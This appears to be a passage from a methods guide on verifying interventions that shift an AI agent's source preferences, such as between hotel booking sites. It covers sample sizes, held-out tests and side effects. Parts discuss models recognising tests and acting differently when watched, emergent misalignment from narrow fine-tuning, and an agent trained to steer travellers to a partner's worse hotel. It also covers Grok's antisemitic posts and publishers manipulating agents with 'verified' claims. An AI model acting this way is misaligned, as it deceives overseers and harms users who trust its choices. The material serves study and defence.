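The developer should also hold out some sources during development. If the intervention is an instruction, these are sites the developer did not look at while choosing the wording. An intervention may have a weaker effect on held-out sources, so the developer should measure the steering error on them separately.

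Changing the format can also weaken an effect. Kumar and Chopra reduced acceptance of endorsed wrong answers by removing the part of the activations that lay along a "source" direction. This lowered acceptance by 64 to 78 percentage points in four models in the original format, but by about 20 to 31 points when the endorsement appeared in a system message or a block of retrieved text.

Changing the topic can even reverse an effect. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, describes a question-answering system that labels each passage with its origin. The labels raised accuracy by 2.1 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 0.7 on another. Before claiming that an instruction works for shopping in general, a developer should test it on groceries and furniture as well as electronics, using several paraphrases of the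 instruction and of the users' requests.

### From two items to a full search

Forced choices between two items are a good first test because they are sensitive and take little compute. Each pair should appear in both orders, and the report should include how often the agent picks the first item, because an intervention that strengthens position bias will seem to reduce the source preference. If the agent picks the first item in 80% of pairs regardless of the source, the label effect cannot exceed 20 points, however strongly the source influences the remaining choices.

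The next test should let the model answer in its own words. Kumar and Chopra point out that people use models this way, and that a free answer can include a made-up justification that a multiple-choice test would miss. But some free answers are hard to classify. Their software could classify 99.9% of Qwen3.5-27B's answers to questions with a wrong-source note, but only 77.3% of Gemini-3.1-Pro's. If an intervention changes how many answers can't be classified, leaving those answers out could create or hide an effect.

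The scoring method can greatly affect the result. Qwen3.5-27B followed the wrong source in 42.7% of its written answers. In another experiment, which measured how often the model gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, the rate was 72.3%. For OLMo-3.1, the rate was higher in written answers, at 83.4% compared with 69.2%. Kumar and Chopra caution against comparing the two experiments directly, but a developer can score the same questions both ways.

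The last test uses the full agent, with its usual prompt, tools and freedom to select several items or none. This step is necessary because an instruction can work in a simple test and fail in a realistic one. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that simple anti-bias prompts, which earlier studies had found effective in controlled tests, failed once the prompt included realistic details such as company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups. Editing the model's activations kept the differences below 2.5% in all the scenarios tested. These results concern race and gender in hiring, so they do not show that steering will hold up better than instructions when an agent chooses between booking sites.

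To measure the label effect in a full search, a developer can put a small program between the search tool and the agent. In randomly chosen searches, the program swaps the names and addresses of two sites before the agent receives the results. The agent still writes its own queries and chooses among the results. The developer should run this test on recorded or invented requests, because swapping labels in a real customer's search would mislead the customer.

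### Models that recognise a test

Another reason Kumar and Chopra used free answers is that a model that recognises a multiple-choice benchmark might default to the correct answer whatever the note claims, which would hide its deference to sources. They do not present this as a finding.

A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the result in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) notes that a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has detected that its simulated actions have no consequences. In a shopping test, an agent might divide its choices evenly between two shops but still favour one of them when choosing for real customers.

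Models often have the information needed to tell tests from ordinary use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), probes of the activations distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models, with an AUC above 0.7. This does not show that the models act on that information, and the evidence on behaviour is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises several findings. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, which shows that such behaviour is possible. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models' behaviour changed little when they stated that they were being tested. Nayan and colleagues (2026) found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities.

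Comparing the intervention with a placebo removes any effect of the agent recognizing the test, as long as that effect is equally strong in both conditions. The comparison does not correct for an intervention that itself makes the test more obvious. For example, an instruction to ignore the booking site, followed by two nearly identical hotels on different sites, looks a lot like a test of bias.

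Developers can partly check whether the agent suspects a test by reading its reasoning. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes a rubric that scores a hedged remark, such as "this might be a test", lower than a confident one. The rubric also counts remarks about being in a sandbox or simulated environment. The developer can compare the label effect in runs with and without such remarks, but a model may recognise a test without writing anything about it. Running the same comparison on an obvious test and on recorded customer requests in the full agent is more informative. If the intervention has a similar effect in both, its success is less likely to be due to the model recognising a test.

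### How many requests a test needs

Suppose an agent picks the hotel labelled Booking.com in 70% of forced choices, and the developer wants to be able to detect a fall to 60%. In terms of the label effect, this is a fall from 40 points to 20. The usual standard is a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. The number of independent trials needed in each condition is approximately:

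n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.6, n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353 trials per condition. Detecting a smaller fall, from 70% to 65%, would take about 1,372.

These figures assume that the trials are independent, which four versions of the same request are not. If one hotel is clearly more attractive, it will tend to win in all four. The design effect is the factor by which this increases the number of trials needed:

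design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of trials per request and ρ is the correlation between trials of the same request. With four trials per request and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the developer needs 353 × 2.5, or about 883 trials, in each condition. That is about 221 requests. The developer can estimate the correlation from a small pilot.

Running the same requests under both conditions usually reduces the number of requests needed. Suppose each request has one trial per condition, and the instruction moves 15% of choices away from Booking.com and 5% towards it. The net fall is still 10 points, but detecting it takes only 7.84 × (0.20 − 0.10²) / 0.10², or about 149 requests.

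The analysis also has to respect the grouping of trials by request. Song and colleagues had 100,158 comparisons for Llama-4-Maverick in shopping, but these came from only 1,466 requests. Treating them all as independent would have made the results look far more certain than they were. The researchers used a method called the bootstrap, which a developer can apply to an intervention as follows:

1. Draw requests at random from the test set, putting each one back after drawing it, until the sample is as large as the original. Some requests will appear several times and others not at all.
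2. Keep all the trials of each drawn request, from every condition.
3. Recalculate the label effects and the responsiveness.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

### Many sources and inconclusive results

A developer who tests 20 sources separately at the 5% level should expect about one false alarm if the intervention does nothing. Song and colleagues used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false alarms to 5% of the significant results on average. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m. The first k results count as significant.

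Suppose five sources have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.025, 0.041 and 0.20. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three sources pass. Without the correction, four would have passed. The correction matters when a developer is looking for any source that responds. It is unnecessary when a claim requires every test to succeed, because a false claim would then have to pass all of them by chance.

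The earlier warning about non-significant preferences applies to responses too. If the label effect falls by 4 points, with an interval from a fall of 14 to a rise of 6, the data are consistent with anything from no response to quite a large one. Song and colleagues' classification includes many similarly uncertain cases. In 1,376 combinations of model and source, the source appeared in so few requests that more than 5% of the bootstrap samples left it out. The method classified 1,373 of these as neutral, mostly because there was so little evidence. To claim that an intervention has no meaningful effect, a developer needs an interval that lies entirely within a margin chosen in advance.

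### Warranted and false switches

An agent's choices can become more even without becoming better. Huang proposes deciding in advance which source should prevail in each test case, then counting how often the agent switches to that source (warranted switches) and how often it switches on matched control cases, where it should have kept its original choice (false switches).

Huang suggests testing cases where a model's memory conflicts with a retrieved document. The model would get the same question with a verified update, a plausible but false update, or a document that does not settle the matter. In another version, the user would ask for the answer according to a fictional document. A model that abandoned its remembered answer in every case would merely have become easier to persuade.

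The idea works for hotels as well. In some requests, the agent picks the worse hotel because it comes from a favoured site, so a switch is warranted. In the matched controls, the favoured site has the better hotel and the agent rightly picks it. Huang gives formulas for a similar comparison of answers before and after an intervention:

- repair rate = wrong choices that become right / all choices that were wrong
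- harm rate = right choices that become wrong / all choices that were right

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 choices, 200 of them wrong. One instruction repairs 100 of the wrong choices and spoils 20 of the right ones, for a repair rate of 50% and a harm rate of 2.5%. A second instruction repairs 160 and spoils 80, for rates of 80% and 10%. Both raise accuracy from 80% to 88%, but the second gives four times as many travellers a worse hotel than they would have had without it.

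Some choices change from one run to the next without any intervention. The developer should therefore use one control run to sort the requests by whether the agent chose correctly, and a second to count how many choices switch by chance. A placebo run shows how many switch just because text was added.

Counting only one kind of switch can be misleading. When Kumar and Chopra removed an "authority" direction from Qwen3.5-27B's activations, the model accepted the wrong source's answer 5.2% of the time, down from 42.7%. They note that the experiment did not test whether the model could still benefit from a correct source, and they suggest a follow-up that measures both how well it rejects false claims and how well it uses correct evidence.

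### Whether the change lasts

A shift may weaken during a long session. In Song and colleagues' label swap, each test was a new conversation with only a system prompt and one message, but a working agent may have read dozens of results since its instructions. To test for this, a developer can place the same pair of hotels after 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens of ordinary search results and measure the label effect at each length, with and without the intervention.

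An intervention can remain effective but miss the level it was set to reach. Lou and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B towards its own memory while strengthening the contrary evidence in the prompt. From the weakest evidence to the strongest, the share of remembered answers fell from 33.7% to 17.1% without steering and from 56.8% to 47.9% with it. The gain from steering grew from 23 to 31 points, but a developer who had set the steering strength to reach 57% with the weakest evidence would have ended up 9 points short with the strongest.

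Kumar and Chopra tested whether their authority direction, fitted on single trivia questions, also affected conversations in which a user keeps repeating a false claim. When they added the direction at every turn, GPT-OSS gave in in 91% of conversations, up from 39%, and Qwen3.5-27B did so in 63%, up from 45%. In three other models, the increase was too small to distinguish from zero. The experiment does not show whether adding the direction only once would have a lasting effect.

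Further training can also undo a shift. Song and colleagues' balanced training largely evened out an existing preference for Amazon. A preference that a developer trains in deliberately may be just as easy to remove, even by training meant for something else, so the developer should repeat the label swap after every round of training.

Customers may not know when a company changes its model, so they can run the same set of requests every month, with and without the intervention. If the label effect changes in both conditions, the model or the search tool has probably changed. If it changes only in the intervention condition and returns to the control level, the intervention has stopped working.

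Each model needs its own test, even among large commercial models. In Kumar and Chopra's experiments, a note attributing a wrong answer to a verified source changed 87.5% of Grok-4.20's correct answers and 44.7% of GPT-5.4's, but only 0.6% of Gemini-3.1-Pro's. An instruction to distrust such notes could make a large difference to Grok-4.20 but would have almost nothing to correct in Gemini-3.1-Pro.

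### An invented verification report

A developer wants a hotel agent to stop favouring site A over site B. Before the test, the developer writes down the claim that an added instruction brings the label effect to within 10 points of zero. The developer chooses the instruction's wording using 100 requests and tests it on 600 others. Every request is run with no added text, with a placebo of equal length and with the instruction. The developer does not use sites C and D when choosing the wording.

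The table gives label effects in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. The intervals come from resampling by request.

| Test | Control | Placebo | Instruction | Instruction minus placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hotels, sites A and B | 40 | 37 | 3 (−3 to 9) | −34 (−41 to −27) |
| Same, with free answers | 38 | 36 | 2 (−4 to 8) | −34 (−41 to −27) |
| Two hotels, held-out sites C and D | 36 | 34 | 17 (11 to 23) | −17 (−24 to −10) |
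| Full search, sites A and B | 24 | 23 | 19 (14 to 24) | −4 (−10 to 2) |
| Two hotels, sites A and B, eight weeks later | 41 | 39 | 1 (−5 to 7) | −38 (−45 to −31) |

At baseline, the agent picks the hotel labelled A in 70% of forced choices, which is a label effect of 40 points. The placebo hardly changes this. With the instruction, the whole interval for the label effect lies between −10 and 10 points, so the agent meets the target. It also meets the target with free answers and after eight weeks.

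On sites C and D, the instruction halves the label effect compared with the placebo, but the interval for the remaining effect lies entirely above the 10-point target. The agent also misses the target in full searches, where the change from the placebo could be zero.

The developer also checks whether the agent switches to the better of two hotels. In 120 requests, site B had the better hotel but the agent had picked site A's. The agent switches to the better hotel in 66 of these requests (55%) with the instruction and in 12 (10%) with the placebo. In 120 matched controls, site A had the better hotel and the agent had picked it. The agent switches to the worse hotel in 6 of these (5%) with the instruction and in 5 (4%) with the placebo. Most of the switches made with the instruction are therefore to the better hotel.

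The instruction works for both forced choices and free answers between two hotels from sites A and B, and the effect lasted at least eight weeks. The effect is weaker on other sites. The developer cannot claim that the instruction works in the agent customers use. To find out why, the developer could put the two hotels into the agent's full prompt, then let the agent select several hotels, then add its earlier searches, measuring the label effect after each change.

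### What each result allows a developer to claim

| Pattern of results | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| The intervention and the placebo have similar effects | Adding text, training or a disturbance changes the choices. The content of the intervention has no demonstrated effect. |
| The label effect falls, but its interval lies outside the acceptable range | The preference responds, but the intervention misses the target. |
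| It works on the sources used in development but not on held-out ones | It works for the named sources only. |
| It works in one subject or with one wording | It works for that subject or wording only. |
| It works in forced choices but not in free answers or full searches | It changes forced choices. It has no demonstrated benefit for users of the agent. |
| Warranted and false switches rise equally | The agent changes its choices more readily, but its judgment has not improved. |
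| It works at first but fails a later test | It worked for the model version and dates tested. |
| The interval for the response includes zero and is wide | The test is inconclusive. |
| It meets the target in every test | It steers the preference to the target in the named agent, model version and subjects, for the period tested. |

The same limits apply to published results. Song and colleagues tested their balanced training only in forced choices between two products, so a developer who wants to use it in a shopping agent still has to run the full search.

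## Measuring side effects on other behaviour

An instruction that sets an agent's preference between Booking.com and Expedia to the intended level can still have harmful side effects. It might stop the agent from choosing a third booking site, make it careless about price, or lead it to overlook a traveller's request for a particular site. A developer can check the behaviours most closely related to the target preference first, starting with how the agent treats other sources and ending with its general ability and conduct.

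### Other sources

When an agent stops picking hotels from Booking.com, it may move all those selections to one rival, or it may select fewer hotels. A developer who measures a single pair of sites won't notice either change. In Song and colleagues' shopping data, 106 sources had enough comparisons to be rated for GPT-5.6-Luna, so a test of one pair would leave 104 of them unmeasured. The model favoured 12 of the 106 and avoided 32.

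A fuller test presents the agent with the same hotels under ten or twenty site names, one of them invented, and compares the Bradley–Terry ratings with and without the intervention. Those ratings always average zero, so if an instruction lowers one site's rating by 1 among 20 sites, each of the others appears to gain about 0.05 even though nothing else has changed. Fixing the invented site's rating at zero in both conditions avoids this, provided the intervention doesn't change how the agent treats an unknown name.

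Even a small change of wording can unintentionally change how a model ranks sources. When Liao and Cao reworded their credibility question in four ways, the rank correlation with the original order of the eight outlets was 0.88 for two of the new versions but only about 0.5 for the other two.

### Distinctions worth keeping

Khan and colleagues found that models favoured ACL, a leading computational linguistics conference, over CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, when the papers were about language, and favoured CVPR when they were about vision. An instruction to ignore the venue might make the models choose each conference 50% of the time for both subjects. This would reduce the label effect to zero, but the agent would also lose a useful clue about which reviewers knew the subject.

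To test for this, a developer can measure an agent's preference for the same source in one subject where the source's name is informative and in another where it is not. An intervention meant to remove only unwarranted preferences should preserve gaps like the one between the agent's preference for the *New England Journal of Medicine* on health papers and on computer vision papers.

Liao and Cao's stronger steering setting failed in this way, because it also removed the differences that Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings support.

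For shops, the developer can remove the price from both listings and count how often the agent picks the shop that charges less. An agent that has learned to ignore shop names altogether will do no better than chance.

### Price, speed and evidence

When Khan and colleagues told GPT-4.1-Nano to choose an Amazon seller by delivery speed, price had less effect on its choices. They show the drop in a chart but do not state its size.

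Some of that drop is unavoidable, because the fastest seller is not always the cheapest. To find out whether the agent has also become careless about price, a developer can offer it two sellers with the same delivery time and different prices. Suppose it picked the cheaper one 80% of the time before the instruction. If it now does so 78% of the time, it still uses price to choose between equally fast sellers. If the figure is 55%, shoppers who ask for fast delivery are paying more without getting their orders any sooner.

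The same method works for any attribute. The developer keeps the site label fixed, changes only the price, the review score or the quality of the evidence, and compares the agent's content sensitivity with and without the intervention.

Content sensitivity can also rise. Liao and Cao's instruction to weigh only the evidence more than doubled the model's response to good sourcing. A developer can fairly call this an improvement, and not count it against the instruction, if they wanted the change and wrote it down beforehand, because it was then a second target. The claim is much less convincing if they decide after seeing the results, because they could then take credit for improvements and find excuses for the rest.

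A second target also needs an upper limit. An agent that gives price too much weight can book a room an hour from the centre to save three dollars. Chang and colleagues' side-effect score counts any movement away from the requested change as an error, so a developer who uses it has to include the extra sensitivity in the request.

### Deference to users

An agent follows what the user wants and may also believe what the user claims. An intervention on source preferences could change either kind of deference.

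To study belief, Kumar and Chopra tested models with notes that credited a wrong answer to "the verified source" and with prompts in which the user claimed to be an expert and gave the same wrong answer. They then removed either a "source" direction or a "user" direction from the activations of three open models and measured the percentage-point change in acceptance of the wrong answer.

| Model | Direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from the user |
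|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

Reducing deference to sources also changed how often all three models agreed with users, by more than chance would explain. Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1 became less likely to accept the user's wrong answer, while GPT-OSS became slightly more likely to accept it. In OLMo-3.1, removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user about as much as removing the user direction did.

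Kumar and Chopra stress that the two kinds of deference are separable, and the table partly supports this. Removing the source direction always had its largest effect on source notes, and removing the user direction had little effect on them. But the two are separable only in the sense that one changes more than the other, so a developer who needs agreement with users to stay unchanged could not rely on this separation.

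The two directions are almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.99, where 1 means identical, so comparing them would not have predicted these results either. Kumar and Chopra suggest, as an interpretation, that both directions mostly encode that somebody has endorsed an answer, and that a small remaining part encodes who. This fits another of their experiments, in which they isolated the part that differs between speakers and used it to push source notes towards the user's side. That closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two kinds of deference.

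The side effect can be larger than the intended effect. Kumar and Chopra also tried a standard steering method that other researchers had developed to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. It lowered agreement with the user's wrong answer by 0.3 to 2.8 points, but lowered deference to sources by 3.3 to 17.0 points. Part of the difference could come from tuning, if Kumar and Chopra chose the layer and strength based on how steering affected responses to source notes.

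A developer can repeat the belief test with hotels by having the user insist that a hotel has a pool when its listing shows that it doesn't. The test should also include users who are right, because an agent that never believes the user would pass a test with only false claims.

The developer should test separately whether the agent still follows the user's wishes. If the system prompt tells the agent to ignore Expedia, the agent may do so even when a traveller writes, "Please find me something on Expedia." The developer should include such requests with and without the intervention and count how often the agent complies.

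### General ability

Yu and colleagues checked whether their steering changed answers it was supposed to leave alone. With steering, OLMo-2 answered 97.4% of questions correctly when the passage agreed with the model's memory, and kept 96.2% of its answers when there was no passage. The researchers had set a minimum of 95% for both.

Their comparisons in Llama-3.1-8B show how these figures depend on the kind of push. All the pushes below were the same size.

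| Push | Correct when passage and memory agree | Unchanged without a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| Random direction | 97.1% | 96.0% |
| Directly towards the passage's answer | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| Radial, with its sign taken from the learned direction | 78.4% | 71.2% |
| Radial, without that sign | 70.1% | 65.0% |

The learned direction did no more damage than a random one, although it changed far more of the answers it was meant to change. Steering with it still changed some answers that the model had given from memory alone. If the OLMo-2 figures cover the same 1,000 questions as the main test, there were about 38 of these, compared with 215 intended changes.

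The agreement check can't detect a loss of judgment about when to trust a passage. When the passage and the model's memory both give Paris, a model will answer correctly whether it copies every passage or ignores every passage. The check without a passage tests only recall. Neither check includes a passage that rightly corrects an outdated memory, which is the case where steering towards memory would do the most harm. Both use short factual questions, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test broader abilities.

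Kumar and Chopra tested the broader abilities of five models after removing the authority direction, using 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam covering many academic subjects, and 200 school maths problems from GSM8K. They detected no loss of accuracy in any model. *SteeringSafety* (2025), a benchmark of side effects from activation steering, likewise found that reasoning scores changed by less than 2% in every case.

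General tests like these are a sensible minimum, but a developer who tunes an intervention until it passes them may only shift the damage to abilities they don't measure. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) reports that a steering strength that satisfied a chosen set of ability tests could still degrade abilities outside that set. The developer should therefore hold back some of the ability tests until the intervention is final, and at least one should use the agent's real job, such as completing a booking that meets all the traveller's requirements.

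### Showing that a change is too small to matter

The failure to detect a loss is only weak evidence that there was none. On MMLU-Pro, Kumar and Chopra estimated a change of 0.0 points for OLMo-3.1, with a 95% interval from −7.9 to +7.9. On the maths problems, Qwen3.5's interval ran from −13.6 to +5.7. The researchers note that they could not rule out losses of about 6 to 14 points across the ten comparisons.

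An equivalence test asks the opposite of the usual question. Instead of asking whether there is evidence of a change, it asks whether there is enough evidence that any change is small:

1. Before the test, choose an equivalence margin, such as 2 percentage points.
2. Measure the success rate with and without the intervention.
3. Calculate the 90% confidence interval for the difference.
4. Claim equivalence only if the whole interval lies between −2 and +2 points.

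The method uses a 90% interval because it combines two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a loss larger than the margin and one to rule out a gain larger than the margin.

Suppose the agent completes 90% of bookings and the intervention truly changes nothing. For an 80% chance of passing, the number of independent trials needed in each condition is about:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / margin²

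With both rates at 0.9 and a margin of 0.02, n = 8.57 × 0.18 / 0.0004, or about 3,900. That is roughly eleven times the 353 trials needed to detect a fall from 70% to 60%. The 2-point margin is one-fifth of that 10-point fall, which alone would multiply the number of trials by 25. The actual increase is smaller because success rates near 90% vary less from sample to sample than rates near 65%.

The calculation is optimistic. If the intervention really causes a 1-point loss, showing that the loss is under 2 points takes about 11,600 trials per condition. The margin should therefore be well above the change the developer expects.

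Some designs need fewer trials. About 1,070 requests are enough if each runs under both conditions and only 5% change between success and failure, equally often in each direction. Widening the margin to 5 points reduces the original 3,900 to about 620. If only losses matter, the developer needs about 2,800 trials for a non-inferiority test, which rules out a loss larger than the margin. Yu and colleagues report an interval of this kind, from −0.018 to +0.024, for the quality of their model's longer answers. If those are proportions, quality fell by less than 2 points at worst.

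The margin should depend on how much harm a failure does. For an agent that makes 10,000 bookings a month, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 200 more failed bookings. A developer might accept a 2-point drop in the quality of the agent's small talk but not in how often it charges the right card.

The more side effects a developer tests, the more likely a harmless intervention is to fail at least one test. If it must pass ten independent equivalence tests, each with 80% power, it will pass them all only about 11% of the time. Raising that chance to about 80% requires 98% power in each test, which takes about 7,100 trials per condition in the booking example. It is more practical to pick two or three side effects that would stop a release, run enough trials to test those for equivalence, and report intervals for the rest without claiming equivalence.

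### Changes in conduct

An intervention can leave an agent's abilities intact but change its other behaviour. *SteeringSafety* found that steering models to refuse fewer requests made them more sycophantic. It also changed scores for explicit bias and moral judgment, severely in Llama-3.1-8B and hardly at all in Qwen-2.5-7B. Steering against hallucination usually had few side effects, but one version of it caused large swings in the political views of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, which would matter to a developer steering a news agent.

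For now, developers have to test for side effects, because they can't reliably predict them from the vectors alone. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) addresses this problem and cites discouraging earlier results. Bas and Novak (2025) found that the similarity between two vectors is a poor predictor of what steering will do, and Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026) found that making vectors perpendicular does not stop one from interfering with the other's behaviour. Similarly, Kumar and Chopra's source and user directions are almost parallel but have quite different effects.

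Training can affect a wider range of behaviour than steering. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that the models also misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming, an effect now called emergent misalignment. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the trained models gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. When the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the misbehaviour on unrelated questions disappeared, so the code's implied purpose mattered more than the code itself.

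Later papers disagree about why this happens. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* attributes it to a small set of directions already present in the model before the training. Keeping activations out of these directions during training reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to a model without this training produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that explanations like this depend too heavily on researchers' definitions of internal features, and asks whether the spread would seem surprising from the original model's point of view.

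None of these experiments trained a source preference. They show that narrow training can affect unrelated behaviour, but not how often this would happen after training on hotels or shops. I suspect it depends on what the examples reward. Song and colleagues' balanced data always rewards choosing the better product, which seems unlikely to teach misconduct. Training an agent to recommend a partner's worse hotel to travellers who trust it is closer to the insecure-code training, since every example rewards letting the user down. Spreading such examples over flights, hotels and car hire may not make them safer, because in the persona experiments, dividing a fixed amount of bad data among more subjects increased broad misalignment.

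A test for side effects needs more than a few general questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but uneven across questions, so a short test could easily miss it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) offers a better template. It measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour before and after training, and compares each harmful training set with a matched harmless one. It also reports ability, coherence and refusals, because a model that has become incoherent can look misaligned. For a source preference, the control copy trained with the site names hidden or shuffled can serve as the harmless comparison.

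### What happened with Grok

Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, shows how hard it is to trace a change in a deployed system's behaviour to one instruction. In early July 2025, xAI revised Grok's published system prompt. The new prompt told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler.

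In its public apology on 12 July, xAI blamed an update to code that feeds the bot. The update was live for 16 hours and made Grok susceptible to users' posts, including those with extremist views. xAI said it had experimented with the instructions to find the ones responsible, and it named lines that told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply in an engaging way, like a human. It did not list the instruction about the media, although the timing makes that instruction an obvious possible cause.

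xAI's statement is the company's own account of its failure, and it gave no results from the experiments. It doesn't show that the media instruction was harmless, or give grounds to call it the cause. To find out, xAI would have had to run the model on the same posts with and without that instruction, keeping everything else the same. Four suspect instructions have 16 possible combinations, which is few enough to test them all.

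### Openness to outside influence

If xAI's account is right, the company's own instructions made Grok easier for strangers to influence. Similarly, an agent that readily changes its source preferences when its operator asks might change them just as readily for a publisher. A booking site, for example, can't edit the agent's system prompt or weights, but it writes the listings the agent reads.

Source preferences may leave a model open to manipulation. In all five open models that Kumar and Chopra tested, a wrong answer persuaded the model most often when it was attributed to a verified source and least often when it was suggested with hedging. Any publisher can write "verified" on its own page. Khan and colleagues warn that bad actors could adjust superficial features of their content to win a model's favour. Liao and Cao describe two attacks on a model that relies on outlets' names: putting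 a weak article under a trusted name to make it credible, and putting a strong article under a distrusted name to discredit it.

Removing the source preference would block both of those attacks, but it would leave the agent more exposed to invented evidence.

However, a model can be swayed by one kind of speaker and not by another. In Kumar and Chopra's tests, a source's endorsement of a wrong answer raised GPT-5.4's error rate by 34.5 points, while the same claim from the user lowered it by 3.1. For Grok-4.20, the figures were increases of 79.6 and 0.8 points. A model that treats sources and users so differently could presumably learn to treat its operator and a publisher differently too. Developers already train models to prioritize some speakers' instructions over others', but Kumar and Chopra point out that this training doesn't cover factual claims. An agent might refuse to follow the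 instruction "book here" in a listing and still believe the listing's claim to be the cheapest.

A developer can compare the operator's influence on an agent with a publisher's by putting the same sentence in the system prompt and then in the site's own listing. If "This site is usually cheap" lowers the label effect by 17 points in the system prompt and by 15 in the listing, the publisher has almost as much control as the operator. If the reduction is only 2 points in the listing, the agent responds mostly to the operator. The developer should run this test before and after any training, since teaching an agent to follow instructions about sources may make it more responsive in both places. Some listings should contain true and relevant facts, such as a lower price, to check that the agent still uses them.
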